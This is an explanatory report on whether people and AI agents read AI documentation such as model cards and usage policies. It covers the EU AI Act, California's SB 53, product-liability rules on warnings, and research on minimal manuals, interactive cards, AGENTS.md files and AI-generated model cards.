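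### Staff training and the new dates

Employees can learn about a system's limits from their employer's training, without opening the system's documents. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has required providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, to address "AI literacy", meaning what their staff know about AI. The original version required them to ensure a sufficient level, as far as they could.

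The EU weakened its AI literacy duty in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires companies to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators said a stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. An employer that offers a good course has probably complied even if some staff learn little.

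The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates now in force are:

| Duty | Applies from | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Weaker wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Information for companies building on general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions and deployers' duties for uses such as hiring and lending (Articles 13 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
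| Instructions and deployers' duties for AI in regulated products (Articles 13 and 26) | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to help companies comply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated this October, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

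Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Researchers therefore can't yet measure whether the duty to follow instructions makes deployers read them, and may not be able to for years.

### Who reads the reports that California requires?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a transparency report on their website when they release a new model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer.

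Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as the report.

The legislature wrote that such reporting was needed to inform "the government and the public". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, emphasises the government, describing SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and let public bodies verify what companies say about risk.

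A deployer can use the lines on intended uses and restrictions, but will find the risk summaries less useful because they cover catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A clinic can't expect the summaries to include how often a model misreads a blood test.

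SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to read the transparency reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious safety incidents, but a developer that publishes an accurate transparency report has complied even if nobody reads it. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, so a deployer misled by a model card can't sue for them.

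A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill called this a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### The presumption that people read warnings

In the United States, a person injured by a product can sue its maker for failing to warn of a danger or for designing it badly. State courts have developed most of this law, and many of them draw on the Restatements, influential summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to proceed.

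The Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose product rules date from 1965, says that a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". Under this rule, a product with an adequate warning is not defective if it is safe for people who follow the warning, so a user who skips the warning generally bears the loss.

Many courts apply a similar presumption in favour of injured people. If the seller gave no adequate warning, these courts presume that the user would have read and followed one. Without this presumption, the user would have to prove how they would have reacted to a warning they never received. The seller can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the user never looked at the warnings that came with the product.

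It is doubtful that people behave as the presumption says. Bakos and colleagues tracked software shoppers and found that hardly any opened a licence, though a label on a dangerous machine is shorter and harder to miss. The presumption's main purpose is to settle which side has to prove what.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 1998, says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A maker that can reasonably remove a danger should do so instead of relying on people to read a warning.

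The Supreme Court of Texas took this position the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez ignored it, but the jury found the design defective because Goodrich could have used a safer bead, the reinforced edge that holds a tyre on its rim. The court upheld that finding despite the warning.

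A safer design could mean training an AI model to refuse requests for medicine doses. But refusals would frustrate nurses who have legitimate questions, and a court would have to consider whether the safer design was reasonable overall.

### Is a deployer like a doctor?

Drug makers usually have to warn the doctor, not the patient, about a prescription medicine's risks. Courts call this the learned-intermediary rule. The doctor has the training to understand a technical warning, knows the patient's history and decides whether the benefits justify the risks. The warning can therefore protect patients who don't read it, provided their doctors do.

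If a doctor doesn't read a drug's warnings, the patient may be left without a claim. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned more clearly about the risk of suicide with an antidepressant. A federal appeals court ruled against her in 2004 because the doctor had not read Pfizer's warnings before prescribing the drug, so the widow could not show that a stronger warning would have changed the decision.

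AI developers might like a similar rule that required them to warn only deployers. A hospital that assigns specialists to assess a tool comes fairly close to the doctor's role, and a doctor who uses the tool to treat a patient comes closer still. A typical software firm is a much poorer fit. It needs no licence, sets up its product once for thousands of customers it never meets, and earns money when they use it. It also doesn't decide whether the product is suitable for each customer, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug.

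Courts have made exceptions to the rule in comparable situations. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic gave a child a polio vaccine without an individual assessment by a doctor. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached the child's parents. A firm that offers a chatbot to anyone who signs up resembles this clinic more than a doctor's practice.

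Rules for suppliers of raw materials may be a better model. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a company that supplied asbestos to a manufacturer, the Supreme Court of California held that such a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the buyer or by selling to a buyer who already knows the danger. In either case, the supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who use the finished product.

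It could be impractical for an asbestos supplier to find and warn every later user. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can warn users more easily, because the model can include a warning in its answer. That makes it harder to justify relying entirely on the deployer to warn users, at least about dangers the model can recognise.

### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of what claimants must prove when a case is too technically complex for them to prove it or when the manufacturer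 fails to disclose evidence.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its instructions and labelling along with its design and reasonably foreseeable uses. According to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

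The directive therefore relies less on people reading warnings than the older US rule does. A customer who ignored a clear warning may still receive less compensation if their own fault contributed to the harm. The directive covers death, injury, psychological harm that a doctor would recognise, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan would have to claim under a different law.

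### An app built on an excluded use

Suppose a firm builds a diabetes app on another company's general-purpose model and sells it in Europe and California. The model developer's usage policy and model card both rule out using the model to calculate medicine doses, but nobody at the firm has opened either document. The app recommends ten times the correct dose of insulin, and a customer ends up in hospital.

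If the app counts as a high-risk medical device and the firm launched it after August 2028, the firm is responsible as its provider under the AI Act. According to *Article 25*, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help by supplying technical documentation and explaining known failures, unless it "clearly specified" that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion protects the original provider whether or not the firm has read it.

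A vaguer policy, such as Anthropic's, which restricts medical uses but doesn't rule them out, might not be enough. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, points out that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to discern, which makes it harder to tell when someone has changed it. In any case, the Act works through regulators and fines, so the customer would have to seek compensation under other laws.

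SB 53 would do little for a customer in California. A developer large enough to be covered meets the law's requirement on that point by including the restriction in its transparency report. The firm has no duties under SB 53 unless it also trains frontier models. One person's hospitalization is also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The Californian customer could sue the firm for selling a badly designed app or failing to warn. The firm's failure to read the developer's documents would be no excuse, and might help show that it was careless. A claim against the developer would be harder, because the developer would argue that it had warned the firm and could expect the firm to heed the warning.

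The customer could reply that the developer should have made the model safer by designing it to refuse to calculate doses. And if the developer's monitoring had shown thousands of dosing requests from the firm's account, the developer could no longer reasonably assume that the firm had heeded the policy.

A European customer could sue the firm under the new directive as the app's manufacturer. The firm would struggle to argue that people should expect an app to recommend ten times the right dose. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the app defective. The developer's best defence would be that the fault lay in the app's design, and the exclusion would support that argument but not settle it.

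In each of these cases, the firm's failure to read either worsens its position or makes no difference. The exclusion mainly helps the developer. The customer had no reason to look for another company's model card, so they depend on the firm having read it or on the developer having built a refusal into the model.

### Do these rules reward length?

Critics of long warnings argue that companies write them to protect themselves. If an extra paragraph costs a developer $500 in staff time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a $20 million claim, it saves the developer an average of $2,000 in claims. If 1,000 people each spend 30 seconds reading it, they lose more than eight hours in total, but the developer doesn't pay for that time. A developer that repeats this calculation for every risk it can think of will produce a very long document.

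Drug labels fit this pattern. *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) examined more than 5,600 US labels and found an average of about 70 side effects per label, with 525 on one. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason, but drug makers also have to satisfy regulators, and a count of side effects can't distinguish the effect of lawsuits from that of regulation.

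A legal requirement to be concise doesn't necessarily keep documents short. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to explain how they use people's data in a "concise" form, but also lists many things the explanation must include. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) tracked privacy policies on popular European websites and found that their average length rose from about 2,100 words in March 2016 to about 3,600 in late May 2018. Article 13 of the AI Act also requires information to be concise while listing many things it must include.

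Some legal rules discourage length. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a burned worker's argument that the warnings on propane cylinders should have been more detailed, reasoning that each additional warning makes the others less noticeable. SB 53 can also make a company more cautious about what it writes, because it can penalize false statements about catastrophic risk and a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. A lawyer worried about those penalties might prefer fewer and vaguer promises.

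Liability doesn't seem to be the main reason system cards are so long. Anthropic was already publishing cards of more than 100 pages by July 2025, before Article 53 applied and before California passed SB 53, although the company may have expected such laws. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. Anthropic's September 2026 card also has a long section on model welfare, which none of these laws requires and which would hardly help the company defend against a claim by an injured customer.

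Usage policies also vary too much for the law alone to explain them. Anthropic's is far longer than Google's, although both companies sell similar products in the same countries. Researchers could test the effect of liability more directly by comparing a company's documents before and after a major lawsuit, or by asking its lawyers which passages they added.

The instructions that Article 13 will require from December 2027 may be more vulnerable to this incentive than system cards are. Each excluded use that a provider lists narrows the purpose it is responsible for, and a deployer that uses the system outside that purpose may take on a provider's responsibilities. The provider therefore has a reason to make the list long, even though each added line makes the deployer less likely to notice the exclusion that applies to its own use.

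## Do shorter, interactive or machine-read documents work better?

Long software manuals also made it hard for readers to find what they needed. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM developed the minimal manual, a short guide built around the tasks people wanted to do. People learned a word processor faster from it than from a manual more than four times as long. Researchers have since tried similar changes on AI documents. Most of their tests measure whether people understand a document or can use it for a set task, and provide little evidence about whether anyone would open it at work.

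### The minimal manual

*The Minimal Manual* (Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues, 1987) started from a commercial manual for the Displaywriter, IBM's word processor. The commercial manual took beginners through drills in a fixed order and did not have them create a document until page 70. Many abandoned the drills and tried to type a letter because of production bias, the desire to get work done rather than spend time learning. One said, "I want to do something, not learn how to do everything."

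The new manual put real tasks first. Learners began typing a letter seven pages in, and the chapter headings described jobs they recognised, such as "Printing Something on Paper" instead of "Menus, Messages, and Helps". The manual was much shorter, at 45 pages. The researchers cut the previews, reviews, drills, index and troubleshooting appendix, none of which they had seen learners use successfully.

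The manual gave more help with errors, however. To cancel a command, people had to hold down one key while pressing another, and those who forgot caused problems that were hard to undo. The manual explained how to recover. It also included questions such as "Can you find this prompt on the screen?" so that learners would notice when something had gone wrong.

Finally, the manual encouraged guided exploration. It invited learners to press the cursor keys and see what happened, and most chapters ended with an open-ended exercise. In earlier work, Carroll and others had replaced a manual with a set of cards with about an eighth as much text. People using the cards learned in less than half the time, but some asked for a proper manual.

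The researchers tested drafts on about 20 learners. One draft told readers to turn the system off, but to remove the diskettes first. Learners seemed to act on the sentence as they read it, and turned the system off too soon. The researchers rewrote it to put the instruction to remove the diskettes first. They also had to add almost half a page on naming documents, because learners could not see why a letter needed a name before they had written it.

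### Two experiments with office workers

In the first experiment, 19 people, mostly professional secretaries, spent up to three days in a simulated office where phones rang and memos arrived for typing. Ten used the minimal manual and nine used the commercial one. They each did eight tasks, studying a group of related topics before each task.

The minimal manual group learned in 40% less time. They also completed 2.7 times as many parts of the tasks, although this figure is high partly because some people in the other group ran out of time. On the three basic tasks, which are a fairer comparison, they completed 50% more. Both groups used the same additional manual for much of the advanced material, and the minimal manual group learned that material faster too.

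The second experiment involved 32 people for one day each, with an observer recording what they did. Half studied before doing the tasks, while the others learned as they worked. People with the minimal manual completed 58% more parts of the tasks and made fewer of the three common errors that the manual specifically addressed. They also made 20% fewer errors overall and spent 10% less time recovering from them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Scores on a test of how well people understood the system's concepts did not differ significantly either.

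Everyone in these experiments had agreed to learn from the manual they received, so the results are good evidence that a better manual helps people understand and act, but they don't show whether more people would open it. Carroll and colleagues were also testing their own design, and warned that the results might not apply outside office work or even to other software.

### Which changes helped

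Ramsay and Oatley (1992), in *Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch*, got similar results with different software. They wrote a minimal manual for an e-mail program and tested it on 30 beginners. Their manual had about 13% as many pages as a commercial one, and people learned 30% faster from it and recovered better from errors.

A minimal manual differs from an ordinary one in several ways, so a simple comparison can't show which of them helps. Black, Carroll and McGuigan (1987), in *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective*, tried to separate them by comparing four manuals for a word processor:

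- a skeletal manual, with only the essential information
- an inferential manual, which left readers to work out some of the essential information
- a rehearsal manual, which added practice to the skeletal version
- a lengthy manual, which added explanations and descriptions to the skeletal version.

People learned best, especially for realistic tasks, from the inferential manual, which left gaps for the reader to fill. *End-user training* (Wiedenbeck, Zila and McConnell, 1995) later reviewed this research and concluded that the shorter length and the gaps each helped.

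The evidence for exploration is weaker. Wiedenbeck and colleagues gave 51 students the same manual, about 12 pages long, for the program HyperCard. Some practised with set exercises, some made up their own practice tasks with guidance, and some did both. Those who had only made up their own tasks were slower and made more mistakes afterwards, including on tasks that went beyond the manual. Two earlier studies cited in the paper found no significant difference between exploration and conventional instruction.

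### What carries over to a model card

Unlike a manual, which explains how to do tasks, a model card mostly describes what might go wrong. The experimental results are less encouraging for that kind of knowledge, since people who did better at the tasks did not do significantly better on the test of concepts.

Leaving gaps for readers to fill would also be risky in a model card. A clinic that wrongly guesses that a model can interpret blood tests may not find out until a patient has been harmed. The card has to state such limits explicitly, even if that makes it longer.

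The other principles are easier to apply to AI documentation. A heading such as "Answering questions about health" would help a deployer more than "Evaluation results". Developers could also put a warning before the step it concerns, as the IBM researchers did with the diskettes. The engineer who has to configure a fallback for Claude's biology safeguards would be more likely to notice the instruction if it appeared next to the sample code for calling the model than if it appeared near the end of a product page.

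Moving an instruction can matter more than rewriting it. If N deployers need an instruction, o is the share who open the document that contains it and a is the share of those who understand it and act on it, the document reaches

N × o × a

deployers. Suppose that 1,000 firms use a model, 5% open its card and 40% of those follow the instruction. The card reaches 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20 firms. A rewrite that raises the 40% to 60% brings the number to 30. If half the firms copy the sample code, and 60% of them follow the same instruction there, it reaches 300. These numbers are invented, but they show why a clearer document achieves little if hardly anyone opens it.

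### Interactive model cards

*Interactive Model Cards* describes two rounds of interviews, the first with ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without such training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. One wondered how many people at work would read a card in advance.

The researchers then interviewed 20 such analysts about a model that classifies text as positive or negative. After exploring the standard card, almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way but could not say what it would output. Three of those who explained it correctly said they were not confident.

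The interactive card began with a plain summary and showed technical details only on request. Analysts could type in their own sentences, see how the model rated them and disagree with the result. The card also showed the model's performance on text mentioning groups defined by race, gender or veteran status, with a warning when there were too few examples to trust the figure. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

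Part of this improvement may come from the design of the interviews. Every analyst saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when the interactive card was demonstrated. The interactive card also had different wording and layout. Crisan and colleagues point out that many of the helpful elements, such as warnings and visual cues, would work in an ordinary card.

The interactive card helped people understand what the model was for, but it was much less helpful on risks. Only four analysts said its ethically difficult examples could stimulate discussion. One agreed that unintended uses were important but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Two objected to more safety guidance because it could give people a false sense of security. The researchers concluded that the card's material on unintended uses, ethics and safety was too ambiguous to act on.

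### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that included a practical task. An impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of a particular use of AI. The researchers condensed this information into a card with short phrases, checkbox tables and a coloured bar showing the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

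The study included 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person wrote two emails supporting or opposing an AI system, using the card for one and a full report for the other. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read licence plates in a car park. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

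| Group | Email rating with report | Email rating with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails with the card and took 17% to 25% less time, including reading time. The gain in quality was larger than the gain in speed. Members of the public with the card got higher ratings than compliance experts with the report.

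The ratings measured how well people used the information to argue for a recommendation, and there was no correct recommendation to compare theirs with. The raters looked for risks and mitigations, which the card set out side by side, so the card may have helped people write emails that scored well without improving their judgment. The report was also short enough for people to read it and write an email in under ten minutes on average. A summary could help more with a 200-page system card, but this experiment can't show how much more.

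Preference is weaker evidence than performance on a task, since people can prefer a document and still not open it. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a small pilot in which 93.5% of practitioners' choices favoured a restructured model card over the original for quick understanding, and 96.8% favoured it as the version to consult. According to the paper, these results are not definitive evidence of better work.

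Bogucka and colleagues cite *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on people without expertise in AI. Participants found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company that wants to look thorough may therefore have a reason to keep the long version.

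### One-page labels and single scores

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for doctors and nurses who use a predictive tool. The label covers how and when to use the tool's output in a clinical decision, and how and when not to. It is closer to a minimal manual than most model cards are, because it is organised around a task the reader has to do. The paper does not measure what clinicians do with the label.

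*Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* proposes a newer design that shows whether medical experts helped develop a product and whether anyone has tested it clinically. If there is no research behind the product, the label must state that. Most model cards on Hugging Face have no limitations section, so readers can't tell whether a developer found no problems or never looked for any.

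*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the shortest possible disclosure, a single number, in a simulated market. Participants could decide for themselves whether, for example, a hotel review was fake, or leave the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. One group had no information about the systems' quality, while another could see each system's accuracy by moving the mouse over it.

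Seeing the accuracy score helped people avoid poor systems, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The gain shrank when poor systems dominated the market. For that market, the researchers also tested full disclosure, which added a data-quality score for each system. Participants given full disclosure avoided the poor systems but underused the good ones. They handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over every decision.

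This experiment concerns the last step, acting on information, and the score appeared where people had to choose. Deployers rarely have such a convenient score. A general-purpose model has no single accuracy score that covers legal summaries, laboratory questions and computer code, and a score for one of these jobs could mislead a firm that needs the model for another.

### What experts would lose

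A one-page label would be little use to expert reviewers such as METR, who need detailed claims to check. Ordinary readers can also want more detail than a summary gives. Some participants in Bogucka and colleagues' experiment preferred the full report for this reason, and one developer worried that the card left out part of the big picture.

Sarkar (2023), in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?*, argues more broadly that designers limit what software can do by insisting that it need no learning, and that they should take learning and documentation more seriously. He also recognises that people avoid the effort because a company can change its software at any time, so time spent learning it may be wasted. Time spent reading a model card may be wasted for the same reason.

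The usual reply is that different readers need different documents. The Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) describes a model in plain language for policymakers and acknowledges that this description would not be enough for AI researchers. Bogucka and colleagues put a code on their card that readers can scan to open the full report. They regard the card as an addition to the report, because a short card can't hold all the evidence for a claim that a company has complied with the law. None of their five measures shows how often readers would scan the code.

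*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a summary and a research view that draw on the same record of a model's test results. Where the research view lists missing technical settings, the summary states in plain language that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. A correction to the record, such as OpenAI's correction to its HealthBench scores, could then appear in both views, whereas a developer with separate documents may correct one and forget the other.

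Someone still has to choose what goes in the summary, and the developer has an interest in that choice. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't cover hallucinations. A regulator or an industry body could reduce the problem by setting the summary's headings, as US officials did with the 31 source attributes for hospital software. Experts would lose nothing if the full document remained available.

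### AI systems that read the documents

A coding agent is an AI system that can write, run and test software on its own. It will read a file that its software automatically gives it, even if a person would find the file dull. Many programmers now include such a file in their projects, often named "AGENTS.md", with an overview of the code and instructions for working on it. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

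Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help coding agents. They gave four agents 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose programmers had written such a file. The agents did the tasks with no file, with an AI-generated file and, for the smaller projects, with the programmers' own file.

Files generated by AI lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the smaller ones, differences that could be due to chance. They also raised the cost of the work by 20% and 23%. The programmers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to do more testing and exploring, and this extra work raised the cost. The experiment used models from 2025, and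 stronger ones may make better use of the files.

A smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), found no improvement in correctness on three projects, though it could have missed an improvement of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the information reduced the number of unnecessary test runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, distinguishes between evidence that an agent read and followed a file and evidence that the instructions were good, which can come only from the results and costs of the work. The same distinction applies to human readers.

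A model card might help an agent more than these files did, because it can contain facts that appear nowhere in a firm's code, such as the need to configure a fallback. The project overviews in the files did not help, and Gloaguen and colleagues advise programmers to include only necessary instructions that the project's other documentation lacks. A short list of required settings, written for agents, would fit this advice much better than a 200-page system card.

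Agents could therefore take over some of the steps that deployers neglect. An agent that builds a model into an application could set up the fallback and copy the licence notice, which few programmers do. But the firm has usually decided what to build before the agent starts work. If the card advises against that use, the warning can change the firm's decision only if the agent raises it and somebody pays attention.

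Firms can also turn the contents of a card into rules for their software. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) examined ten model cards and ten similar documents about datasets. They found many statements that they could rewrite by hand as requirements for what a program must do. For example, Mitchell and colleagues' sample warning against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens could become "if a text has fewer than 100 tokens, the program shall reject it". The product would then enforce the limit even for users who had never seen the card. The study does not show that firms use cards this way.

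### Answers and cards written by AI

A deployer can also give a system card to an AI assistant and ask whether it covers insulin doses. This could solve the problem of search terms, because an assistant can recognise a relevant passage even if the developer used different words. But the assistant may leave out a qualification or add something that is not in the card, and a deployer who reads only the answer won't notice.

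*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes a test of whether Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could rearrange 48 long model cards under standard headings without changing their content. The researchers broke each original card into a checklist, typically of about 69 facts, and looked for those facts in the new version. In the median case, 4.5% were missing, or about three facts out of 69. Invented content was rare. This is a good result for a tidier card, but one of the missing facts could be a limit that a deployer needs to know.

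The same researchers had a model use papers, settings files and other material to write new cards for the 48 models. Of these, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and most of the others had an error in only one section. In some errors the model speculated, and in others it cited a source that did not support the text. The generated sections on caveats and recommendations, which are among those a deployer most needs, were less similar to the originals than the factual sections were.

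In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with 2,541 models and datasets, in which AI systems had to write a card from a research paper alone. They found that systems that filled in more of the card tended to be less faithful to the paper. While preparing the test, they also compared drafts by three models, which agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because there was so little evidence on the subject to write about.

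Generated cards could still help with the third of Hugging Face models that have no card. But the generator in the 48-model study relied most on the models' research papers, and an obscure model without a card may not have a paper either. Even with good sources, an AI system can only report tests that somebody has run. If a developer never checked how a model handles medical questions, a generated card can list that information as missing, but the deployer will still have to run the test.
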